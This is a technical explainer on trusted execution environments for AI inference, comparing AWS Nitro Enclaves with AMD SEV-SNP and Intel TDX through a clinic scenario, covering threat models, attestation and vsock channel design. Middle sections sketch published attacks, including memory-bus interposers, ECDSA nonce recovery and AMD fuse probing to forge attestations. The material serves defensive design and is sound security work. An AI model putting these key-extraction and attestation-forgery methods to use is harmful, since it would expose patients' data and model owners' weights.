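# Trusted Execution Environments for AI Inference: What the Host Can Observe and What Attestation Proves

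## The parties, and what each must trust

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs software in memory that the rest of the computer's software cannot read or change. It lets people process sensitive data on somebody else's machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a version called Nitro Enclaves since 2020 (AWS, 2026). AMD and Intel build their own versions, SEV-SNP and TDX, into their server processors. Developers now run AI software in all of these, sometimes to keep users' text private and sometimes to prevent theft of the model.

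### Why encryption is not enough

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a standard text from an industry body, distinguishes data "at rest" on a disk, "in transit" over a network, and "in use" while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states but not the third, because the processor has to decrypt the data before computing on it.

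In a language model, for example, a tokenizer first cuts the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. The model then processes the whole prompt, combining those numbers with its weights (the billions of values fixed by training) in a long series of matrix multiplications. This produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before running again for the next. All of this happens on plaintext. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the premise that the computation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

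On an ordinary cloud server, anyone with root access (full administrator rights) to the operating system can read that plaintext. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that cloud providers respond with background checks and access audits, which restrain staff but don't limit the hypervisor's control over memory.

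Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by allowing computation on encrypted values without the key, but it can multiply running time and data size by up to 10,000, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own tests, Meta's Llama 2 models lost roughly 4% to 11% of throughput when run inside Intel's enclaves on a single processor socket. An enclave adds much less overhead because the processor still works on plaintext, and the enclave only restricts who else can access it.

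### Isolation, measurement and attestation

A Nitro enclave is a virtual machine with its own kernel, memory and processors. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, a customer creates one by splitting off processors and memory from a virtual machine on EC2, Amazon's rental service for virtual machines. The original machine is called the parent instance. The enclave has no network connection or lasting storage, so everything that enters or leaves it passes through the parent.

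Isolation is of little use to a remote user who cannot tell which program is inside the enclave. The platform therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software it loads into the enclave. A hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The platform then signs an attestation, a statement containing that measurement. The verifier, the party that wants to rely on the enclave, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the two match, the verifier knows which program the platform loaded. That program may still be harmful, because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity" (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*).

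The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Xie and colleagues include the verifier's own checking code in it. Even a flawless enclave does not protect a user whose checking code accepts every measurement.

### A clinic and its note

Suppose a clinic wants to summarize a patient note and sends it to a language model. The operator is the company that runs the model in a Nitro enclave on EC2. It sells the service and controls the parent instance. A separate model owner has licensed the weights to the operator. AWS is the cloud provider. The chip maker may be Intel, AMD or AWS itself, with its Graviton processors. One company often fills two of these roles, but the interests differ even then.

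The clinic wants to hide the note and the summary from the operator, the model owner and AWS. It also wants to know that the software inside the enclave does not log the note or send a copy elsewhere.

The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the operator, AWS and the clinic. The clinic should receive only the model's answers.

The operator wants to prove that its staff cannot read patient notes, and therefore cannot leak them, so customers need not take its word for it. It may also have secrets of its own. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers treat their system prompts, the standing instructions to a model, as proprietary. Such an operator wants to hide its prompt from the clinic, which conflicts with the clinic's wish to know everything that handles its note.

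AWS has no stake in the content, but it must protect its infrastructure from all its tenants and keep control of its machines. *Tyche* (2025), which proposes a new isolation system, gives an example similar to the clinic's, in which the user, the model owner and the cloud provider all distrust one another and the provider verifies that it can still reclaim its hardware. The chip maker never handles the note, but where its chips sign attestations, it must keep the root signing key secret from everyone.

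Each party in such a list is trusted only for particular things. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for confidential virtual machines with GPUs, the platform operator is trusted to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of running memory. The data owner is trusted to decide what data enters the service, but not with the weights. The program inside the enclave is the one place where the weights and the data are both in plaintext. The clinic and the model owner therefore depend on the same code, and possibly neither of them wrote it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source.

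### The two meanings of "host"

Writers on enclaves use "the host" for the untrusted software around the enclave. Which software that is depends on the design.

| | AWS Nitro Enclaves | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What the design protects | A virtual machine split off from an EC2 instance | A whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine |
| "The host" | The parent instance, including its kernel and its administrators | The hypervisor and everything it runs outside the protected machine |
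| Who controls the host | The operator, a customer of AWS | The cloud provider |
| Status of the hypervisor | Trusted: it enforces the isolation | Untrusted: the processor enforces the isolation against it |
| Whose key signs the attestation | AWS's | AMD's or Intel's |
| Whom the clinic must trust | AWS, for isolation and attestation alike | The chip maker, and the cloud provider as keeper of the physical machine |

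The difference comes from each design's purpose. AWS's *Confidential computing* separates two aims, protection from the cloud provider and protection from the customer's own staff and software. AWS assigns the first to its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor under every modern EC2 instance, which is designed so that no AWS employee can log in to a server or read an instance's memory. Nitro Enclaves serve the second aim, so an enclave protects the clinic from the operator, which is AWS's customer. It has the same protection against AWS as an ordinary EC2 instance.

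In a confidential virtual machine, by contrast, the processor shuts out the cloud provider's hypervisor, but the operator chooses the software inside the machine, and an operator who leaves itself a login can read every note. To exclude itself, the operator must build an image without such access and let customers verify the build. *Security Model*, from the AI company Cohere, describes such a service. Cohere lists itself among the parties that customers need not trust, and bases this claim on a reproducible build pipeline and open-source container images that outsiders can check.

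### One company or two

In the Nitro design, AWS holds both the infrastructure and the attestation key because the Nitro hypervisor isolates the enclave from its parent. This lets the hypervisor record what it loaded, and it generates and signs the attestation document. The rest of the platform also belongs to AWS, including the Nitro cards, which handle input and output, and the Nitro security chip, which guards the firmware at start-up (AWS, 2024). Intel or AMD may have made the main processor, which must work correctly, but neither company vouches for the enclave. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that Nitro Enclaves can run on Intel, AMD and Graviton machines because they don't depend on any one processor's enclave instructions. It adds that the role of the dedicated Nitro hardware in protecting the enclaves is unclear.

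With SEV-SNP and TDX, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and owns the building, while AMD or Intel supplies the isolation and keeps the root key at the top of the certificate chain behind each attestation signature. To deceive the clinic about the software in the machine, the cloud provider would need the chip maker's help or a flaw in the chip. AWS would need neither to deceive the clinic about a Nitro enclave, because it could, in principle, read the memory through its own hypervisor and sign a false attestation document with its own key. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, left Nitro Enclaves out of its comparison because Amazon is both hardware vendor and cloud provider.

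Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body for digital health, which requires enclaves for electronic patient records and wants infrastructure providers to be technically unable to access the cryptographic keys. A design in which the provider vouches for itself is a poor fit for customers under such a rule.

In practice, however, one company usually both houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, as Asad and colleagues concede. A customer of SEV-SNP therefore trusts that company not to attack the hardware while distrusting its software. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider kept control over critical parts of the trusted software. In AWS's SEV-SNP service, the measurement at launch covered only the virtual firmware, and a closed-source AWS tool modified the customer's disk image before launch, so the customer could not verify the operating system.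 On that evidence, a clinic that chose SEV-SNP on AWS to avoid trusting AWS would still have had to trust it in part.

AWS has responded by offering reasons to trust it. The company's timeline lists a 2023 outside review by NCC of the Nitro System's security claims and, in 2026, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component formally verified (mathematically proved) to keep virtual machines isolated. Such a proof makes an accidental hole in the isolation less likely, but it does not add a second company whose agreement AWS would need.

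### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the design promises in spite of it. In the clinic example the attacker controls the parent instance. It may be the operator itself, a dishonest employee or an intruder who has broken in. The attacker has three powers:

- It has root access and controls the parent's kernel. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a security firm's guide for developers, extends this to the driver through which the parent manages its enclaves.
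- It carries all traffic between the clinic and the enclave. It can record, delay, drop, replay or redirect messages, and it can pose as the enclave to the clinic or as the clinic to the enclave.
- It can start, stop and replace enclaves at will. Nothing prevents it from launching an altered copy of the software, or from running the genuine program and the altered one side by side.

The design is meant to prevent this attacker from reading the note, the summary or the weights inside the genuine enclave, or changing them there undetected. Isolation alone is not enough because of the attacker's third power. The hypervisor protects an altered program just as it protects the real one, and only attestation lets the clinic tell them apart before it sends the note.

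The promise depends on the Nitro hypervisor behaving correctly, AWS keeping its signing keys secret, the cryptography holding, and the code inside the enclave being sound. An outsider can bypass the isolation by sending a malformed request through the public interface to exploit a bug in that code. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat the compromise of any one component in an enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave.

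For SEV-SNP and TDX, the attacker controls the next level down, the hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, this also lets the attacker choose which physical memory backs the protected machine, inject interrupts, pause and snapshot the machine, and control the devices attached to it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same boundary for Intel's design, and also treats the machine's start-up firmware as hostile.

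None of these designs guarantees availability. The parent instance can shut down its enclave at any time, and a hypervisor can deny a confidential virtual machine the memory or processor time it needs. *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, by Kleen and Reshetova, therefore puts denial of service out of scope for TDX. In the clinic's case, the operator can refuse to summarise the note, or stop halfway, without breaking any guarantee.

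Published threat models disagree about physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects protection against simple ones, such as spying on the connection between processor and memory, and excludes only long and invasive work on the chip. Asad and colleagues place tampering with the memory connection outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Side channels, through which secrets leak in timing or in the use of shared hardware, are also commonly excluded, and Cohere lists them as a residual risk together with the timing and size of messages. These exclusions limit what the designer promises, but an attacker may still be able to use the excluded attacks. For example, the operator of a Nitro enclave cannot physically probe Amazon's server, but it can time every message that passes through the parent.

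### Three uses in AI

One use is to hide prompts and answers, as the clinic wants. Cohere's service encrypts each request on the customer's machine, and only the protected environment holds the key to decrypt it. WhatsApp's Private Processing applies the same idea to AI features for private messages. The protection can also guard against just one party on the route. Xie and colleagues put a router, an intermediary that forwards requests from coding assistants to model providers, inside an enclave. The router's operator can no longer read or rewrite the traffic, but the model provider still receives the prompt in plaintext.

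Trusted execution environments can also hide a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner who deploys a model on someone else's cloud, or on a customer's own premises, without handing over a readable copy. The owner, not the user, then demands an attestation before the weights become readable. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives protecting model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology. For models with dangerous capabilities, where theft by a state is a serious concern, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available.

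Enclaves can also prove which software ran, even when the user's text is not hidden. Jin and colleagues use a Nitro enclave to show that an AI agent's reply passed through a particular open-source safety filter. Their design assumes that the agent's developer can read both the question and the answer. The developer cannot produce a valid proof without running the filter.

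## How the host is kept out of enclave memory, and how this has failed

The parent instance copies a Nitro enclave's software into some of its own memory, and isolation begins when the hypervisor takes that memory away from the parent. SEV-SNP and TDX cannot rely on the hypervisor for isolation, so they encrypt the memory and check each page's owner. Researchers have defeated these protections with cheap devices attached to a server's memory and, on some AMD chips, with software alone.

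### Launching a Nitro enclave

The operator first builds an enclave image file (EIF), which holds a Linux kernel, its boot command line and the file systems containing the application. It then starts the enclave from the parent instance. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* page and Trail of Bits describe the launch, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An administrator of the parent sets aside a pool of processors for enclaves.
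2. A process on the parent requests an enclave through a driver, which passes the request to the Nitro hypervisor. The parent's kernel gives up the processors and memory as if someone had unplugged them. An enclave needs at least 64 MiB, in contiguous blocks of 2 MiB or more.
3. The parent copies the image into the reserved memory.
4. The parent asks the hypervisor to start the enclave. The hypervisor removes the parent's access and boots the image as a separate virtual machine. It also measures the image, for use in attestation.
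5. The enclave's first program sends a single byte to the parent to signal that it has booted.
6. When the enclave stops, the hypervisor clears its memory before returning it to the parent.

The parent can alter the image at any time before the handover, but doing so changes the measurement. The parent can also read everything in the image, so a model owner who wants to hide weights from the operator cannot put them there unencrypted.

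The hypervisor removes the parent's access through the address translation built into modern processors. The operating system in a virtual machine uses addresses it treats as physical, but the processor translates them again through tables that only the hypervisor can edit. Once the parent's tables no longer map the enclave's pages, no program on the parent can reach those pages, whatever its privileges. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* attributes the isolation to the same hypervisor technology that separates EC2 instances from each other.

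An enclave has no disk, so its files also take up memory. Trail of Bits estimated that files can fill about 40% to 50% of the enclave's total memory. An operator who stores a model's weights as ordinary files in the enclave would therefore have to reserve at least two to two and a half times the size of the weights in memory.

### Which processors an enclave can use

Trail of Bits worked out the rules for processors from AWS's documentation and the source code of its command-line tool. An enclave must take whole cores, but never core 0, which stays with the parent. The enclave's cores and memory must all come from one NUMA node, a group of cores with its own nearby memory.

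The whole-core rule exists because a core can often run two threads at once, and the two threads share its fastest caches. A parent running on one thread could time its own memory accesses and learn something about an enclave on the other. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* confirms that an enclave shares neither cores nor memory with its parent. The enclave and parent may still share the larger, slower L3 cache.

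The AWS c5.4xlarge instance type has eight cores with two threads each and 32 GiB of memory. An enclave on it could take at most seven cores. AWS does not offer enclaves on single-core instances, bare-metal instances, or burstable instances, which may take turns on a core with other customers' instances.

### What the parent can still do

If the parent stops the enclave, everything in the enclave's memory is lost. Nitro has no built-in way to seal data (encrypt it so that only the same enclave can decrypt it later), so a half-finished summary of the clinic's note is lost unless the application has saved it in its own encrypted storage. Restarting the enclave also returns the program to its initial state. If the model owner uses a counter in enclave memory to limit queries, the operator could reset it this way.

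The parent can also starve the enclave by giving it too few cores or too little memory at launch. Outside users can exhaust its resources by sending more data than the program can store, so Trail of Bits recommends limiting how much each user can save.

Finally, the parent can start a different image. Trail of Bits found by experiment that the hypervisor verifies a checksum in the image file, but this only catches accidental damage, since anyone can compute a correct checksum for an altered file. According to AWS's *Working with multiple enclaves* (2025), one parent can run up to four enclaves, so an operator could use the genuine enclave to answer attestation requests and send patient notes to an altered one.

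### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The isolation depends on the Nitro hypervisor, which also contains device drivers and AWS's business logic. A bug in either could break the isolation. AWS has responded by moving the critical part into a smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it announced in December 2025. InfoQ (2026) reported its release in June 2026 on instances with Graviton5, AWS's newest in-house processor.

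The engine runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says its main task is to control the second-stage translation tables. It also mediates all access to the virtual machines' registers and devices, according to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that it must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

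AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust so that its researchers could prove theorems about the code. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the models and proofs at about 330,000 lines and describe three kinds of result:

- **Functional correctness:** the engine does what its specification requires, always finishes, and never crashes or misuses memory.
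- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other machine unchanged.
- **Confidentiality:** an observer outside a virtual machine learns nothing about its private state, apart from information that the rules permit it to release.

The definition of confidentiality compares two hypothetical copies of the same server that differ only in the private data of one virtual machine, so an observer elsewhere on the server cannot tell them apart. The proof shows that this remains true after any operation. If an operation copied even one private bit to a place the observer could see, the copies would look different and the proof would fail.

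The proofs do not yet cover the engine's PCI device management or virtual interrupt controller. Mulligan's announcement described the engine as correct "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues give a narrower list, which includes the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some memory-fault handling.

According to Saidi, the proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article reposted by the University of Washington, adds that the proofs use a formal specification of the Graviton5 architecture. If the chip doesn't match that specification, isolation could fail even if the proofs contain no errors. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but for now customers mostly have to rely on the company's claims about them.

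It is unclear how far this applies to enclaves. Saidi, Amazon Science and Chong and colleagues all write about virtual machines in general and do not mention Nitro Enclaves. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) presents the engine and the enclaves on separate slides without connecting them. An enclave is a virtual machine, and AWS states that it has the same isolation as any other EC2 instance, so the core results probably hold for a running enclave on Graviton5. They are less certain to hold during launch, because launching an enclave includes steps that ordinary virtual machines don't need, such as taking memory from a running parent instance. Enclaves on Intel, AMD and older Graviton processors do not have the engine.

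### Keeping out the hypervisor

SEV-SNP and TDX have to protect memory from the software that manages it. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's method. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. The controller encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Data in the chip's caches and registers is in plaintext. The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

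Encryption hides the clinic's note, but it doesn't stop the hypervisor from moving encrypted pages. The hypervisor controls the second-stage translation tables, so it could point an address at a different page. It could also restore an old copy of a page, so that the program works on outdated data.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page should appear in that machine's memory, and whether the machine has accepted it. The hypervisor assigns pages, but only the virtual machine can accept them, and every new assignment clears the acceptance mark.

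A hypervisor trying to replace page X, which holds the note, with page Y would assign Y to the virtual machine at the same address and change the translation tables to match. When the program next reads that address, the processor looks up the entry for Y, finds no acceptance mark and raises a fault. The operating system inside the virtual machine has already accepted a page at this address, so it can tell that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and it should shut down. If it accepted Y instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will. The protection therefore depends partly on the software inside the virtual machine behaving correctly.

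Intel's TDX instead uses Intel-signed software called the TDX module, which runs on the main processor in a mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The module manages the translation tables for each protected machine's private memory and records which machine owns each page. As in AMD's design, the memory controller encrypts each machine's data with a separate key.

### Attacks through the memory bus

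Both companies' server designs use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could encrypt only 512 MB. Intel accepted the weaker scheme to protect up to 1 TB.

An attacker who can watch the ciphertext can exploit the repetition. One way to watch it is with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the signals passing between them. By the end of October 2025, researchers had made three interposer attacks public.

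WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke SGX, an older Intel design that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The team made the enclave write known values and recorded the ciphertext of each to build a dictionary for decoding other traffic (Keysight, 2025). They used it to recover the machine's attestation signing key, which took 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

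Battering RAM, an attack by a European team, appeared within days of WireTap, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. Its interposer also alters the signals so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cells. Ownership checks such as AMD's work by address, so an attacker can read or overwrite a protected page's ciphertext through a second address that the table lists as the attacker's.

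After an earlier attack, BadRAM, AMD added a check for duplicate addresses that runs when the server starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes that Battering RAM evades this check by creating the duplicates after startup. Keysight reports that the WireTap and Battering RAM interposers cost $50 to $1,000 and that the attacks defeated both confidentiality and attestation.

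Both these attacks worked on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the method to DDR5, the type in newer servers, and to TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser.

They also needed control of the host's operating system. They changed its kernel so that the data they wanted landed on the one memory module they could watch. They then flushed the caches to force that data onto the bus, and paused the enclave at chosen moments to match its steps to the recording.

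Their target on Intel machines was a key that certifies attestations. The signing algorithm, ECDSA, uses a private key *d* and, for each signature, a fresh secret number *k*. A signature on a message with hash *z* consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to find the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

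To compute *r*, the software first fills a table with multiples of a point on a curve. It then works through *k* a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which table entry to read. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software wrote the table. When the software later read an entry, they recognised the ciphertext and learned the corresponding bits of *k*, which let them recover the key from a single signature.

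The server had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", when the researchers took the key. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the extraction took about 15 minutes, and the team forged a TDX attestation that passed at the same level despite its nonsensical measurements. Chuang and colleagues also ran a language model's front end without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation check for confidential GPUs.

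Researchers using a probe attached to the memory bus extracted signing keys from the cryptographic library OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature keeps the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it has no effect on such a probe.

### A software-only attack on AMD's root secret

Shen and Qin extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys without opening the server. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with these powers. An administrator can rewrite the firmware remotely through the server's management controller.

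Each Milan chip signs attestation reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip derives this key from a secret 256-bit root seed, stored in microscopic fuses, and from the version numbers of its firmware. In simplified form, the seed for firmware version *v* is

*S*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*R*)

where *R* is the root seed and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function *H*. Newer firmware goes through fewer rounds of hashing. Someone who steals *S*₃ can hash it again to get *S*₂, but cannot reverse the hash to get *S*₄. If attackers break an old version, AMD can issue an update with a higher number, and a verifier who insists on the new version is safe. All of this depends on keeping *R* secret.

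The attack has two stages. In the first, MilanLaunchy, the attacker installs an old version of the firmware and uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can change the first instruction that runs and redirect the chip to other code. This stage yields only the seed for the old version, so AMD's version numbers still protect customers at this point.

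The second stage, BadFuse, removes that protection. The chip blocks its firmware from reading the root seed's fuses but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. The attacker sets one bit to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether the seed that the chip derives has changed, which happens only if the bit was originally 0. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole root seed and can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

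Shen and Qin also describe a shorter route, in which the attacker burns the hash of its own public key into the chip. The chip then accepts the attacker's firmware as version 255, and the formula gives *R* itself for that version.

AMD published a security notice about MilanLaunchy in May 2026. In April, it had replied to the report of BadFuse that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy and thus on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reasoning is weak because AMD's remedy for the 2021 flaw, raising the version number, only works if an attacker on old firmware cannot reach the root seed, and BadFuse reaches it. AMD cannot rewrite the start-up code in existing chips, so they remain vulnerable to MilanLaunchy. Requiring up-to-date firmware does not help against a forged attestation report, because the forger can fill in any version. A cautious verifier would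 have to reject all Milan chips or accept only those it has other reasons to trust.

Later AMD generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin carried out their experiments only on Milan.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

If an attacker reads the clinic's note from an enclave's memory, the clinic has lost one note. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker can set up an ordinary, unprotected server and sign a statement that the server is running the genuine program in a genuine enclave. The clinic would find the signature and measurement correct and send the server all its notes. A model owner who relies on attestation to decide when to release weights would lose them in the same way.

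Chuang and colleagues point out that with one leaked Intel key they could sign false attestations on any processor, not only the one the key came from. An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and use it against anyone who accepts every genuine Intel chip, without breaking into a data centre. Physical security at the clinic's usual provider doesn't prevent this unless the clinic also checks that the key belongs to a chip in that provider's building. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to add such checks, either by verifying a machine's location or by keeping a list of approved processors.

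The chip makers have not changed their position on physical attacks. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks with interposers are out of scope. On the same day, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

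Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude physical access from its promises. This is reasonable if a trustworthy company guards the server. But some customers use enclaves to avoid having to trust whoever has the machine. Chuang and colleagues found this in blockchain networks, which anyone can join with their own server. An AI company that ran confidential virtual machines on its own premises and asked customers to trust the attestation alone would have the same problem.

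### What this means for Nitro Enclaves

All four attacks targeted SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. The operator of a Nitro enclave could not carry them out, because the operator rents a virtual machine and cannot attach an interposer to Amazon's server or rewrite its firmware. The stolen keys also cannot forge Nitro attestations, which AWS signs with its own certificates, so a forger with an Intel key could deceive a clinic that accepts TDX but not one that accepts only Nitro.

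An AWS employee with access to the hardware might still be able to use an interposer. Wilson says the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, but does not explain whether this includes a device between the processor and its memory. Nitro customers already have to trust AWS, so such an attack would not break any promise to keep AWS out. The Milan attack is more serious for someone who rents a SEV-SNP machine to avoid trusting the cloud provider, because the provider controls the firmware and could carry out the attack without touching the server.

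## The vsock channel and the enclave's other inputs from outside

Because a Nitro enclave has no network card or disk, the parent instance carries the clinic's note in and the summary out, and stores anything the enclave needs to keep after a shutdown. The enclave gets its clock and part of its randomness from the Nitro platform instead.

### Addresses on the vsock

An enclave and its parent communicate over a vsock, which programs use much like a network connection. *Nitriding* (Winter, Giles and colleagues, 2022) notes that vsock originally connected hypervisors to their virtual machines, and that AWS repurposed it for enclaves.

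A vsock address consists of two 32-bit numbers, according to AWS's *Getting started*. The context identifier (CID) selects the machine, and the port selects a program on it. The parent is always at CID 3, and the first enclave gets CID 16 by default. If a program in that enclave listens on port 5000, a program on the parent connects to 16:5000. The enclave can also open connections. For example, it sends a one-byte boot signal to port 9000 at CID 3, according to QEMU's *‘nitro-enclave’ virtual machine (nitro-enclave)*, the manual page for an emulator of Nitro enclaves.

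Enclaves on the same parent have different CIDs and cannot connect to each other. Nobody can log in to an enclave remotely. An operator can start one in debug mode and read its console output, but the attestation then contains zeros in place of the measurements.

### The clinic's request, hop by hop

An AWS blog post describes a typical design for a public service. In that design, the clinic's note would travel as follows:

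1. The clinic's computer opens a connection with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and encrypts the note. Only the clinic has the plaintext.
2. The encrypted data crosses the internet to a load balancer, which forwards it to a parent instance. The load balancer cannot read it.
3. A proxy on the parent copies the data from the network to the vsock. The parent sees ciphertext, along with its length and timing.
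4. Software inside the enclave decrypts the data and passes the note to the application. The plaintext is now in enclave memory.
5. The application runs the model and produces the summary. The enclave encrypts it and sends it back along the same route, and the clinic decrypts it.

If TLS ended on the parent, the operator could read the note at step 3 and the summary on its way back. Encrypting the note again before it crossed the vsock would not help, because the parent would already have it in plaintext.

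AWS's sample code in *Getting started* terminates HTTPS on the parent. Its web server forwards a field named "ciphertext" to the enclave, so the note is protected only if the clinic has already encrypted that field with a key the parent lacks. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a service that forwards prompts to model providers. A relay on the parent carries only opaque messages between the client and the enclave.

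AWS (2025) also offers a version of its certificate service in which the enclave holds the TLS private key while the web server, NGINX or Apache, runs on the parent. The server sends each operation that needs the key to the enclave, so an intruder on the parent cannot copy the key. This helps a company protect its website's identity, but it would not hide the clinic's note from the operator, because the server still decrypts every request on the parent.

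### What a malicious parent can do to the channel

Even when TLS ends in the enclave, the parent can still interfere with the connection.

| What the parent does | Does TLS ending in the enclave stop it? |
|---|---|
| Drops or delays messages | No |
| Alters, reorders or repeats data within a connection | Yes, the receiver detects it and closes the connection |
| Replays a recorded connection later | Yes, because each connection has new keys; TLS 1.3's optional "early data" is an exception |
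| Cuts an answer short | No, but the clinic can detect it if a complete answer has an end marker |
| Sends the note to the wrong enclave | Yes, unless that enclave has the same TLS key |
| Poses as the enclave | Only if the clinic also checks that the TLS key belongs to the attested enclave |
| Poses as the clinic | Only if the enclave also authenticates its clients |
| Sends malformed input | No |

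A normal website certificate does not prevent the parent from posing as the enclave. Winter and colleagues point out that the parent and the enclave share an internet address, so the parent can obtain its own valid certificate for the same domain name. The clinic's browser would accept that certificate, so the clinic needs an attestation that identifies the enclave's own certificate.

Malformed input is a threat because the parent can connect to the enclave as if it were a customer, or send damaged network packets that the enclave's networking code has to process before it can authenticate anyone. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the parent may send. In the router built by Xie and colleagues, the messages that control where a prompt goes have eighteen fields in total, and none can carry the prompt or a network address. The host can choose a model provider only by name, from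 a list of three valid entries inside the measured image, which gives it at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of influence over each request's destination. The host can still choose which account pays for the request, or make it fail.

### Common coding faults

A vsock connection normally delivers a stream of bytes with no marks between messages. A 10,000-byte request may arrive in several pieces, so the program has to keep reading until it has the whole message. Trail of Bits lists two cases that programmers often get wrong. If a signal from the operating system interrupts a read, the program should retry it. If a read returns zero bytes, the other side has closed the connection and the program should stop reading. Otherwise, it may loop forever.

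AWS's sample enclave reads each request with a single call that takes at most 4,096 bytes, then parses the result as JSON. A longer request would leave the JSON incomplete, so the parser would raise an error that the code doesn't catch, and the program would stop. An outsider could trigger this by posting a long enough message to the web server on the parent.

The sample also handles one connection at a time and sets no time limit, so a single connection that sends nothing would block all the others. AWS suggests using several threads, which keeps one slow user from blocking the rest. But the threads must coordinate access to shared data, and each idle connection still uses resources until it times out. The parent can shut down the enclave anyway, so these faults matter mainly when outside users can exploit them.

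Error messages can leak secrets. Some older encryption schemes add padding to a message before encrypting it. If the enclave reports "bad padding" for some altered ciphertexts and a different error for others, an attacker can submit many altered copies and gradually work out the plaintext. Separate errors for "unknown user" and "wrong password" also reveal which clinics have accounts. Trail of Bits recommends keeping errors as generic as the service's needs allow.

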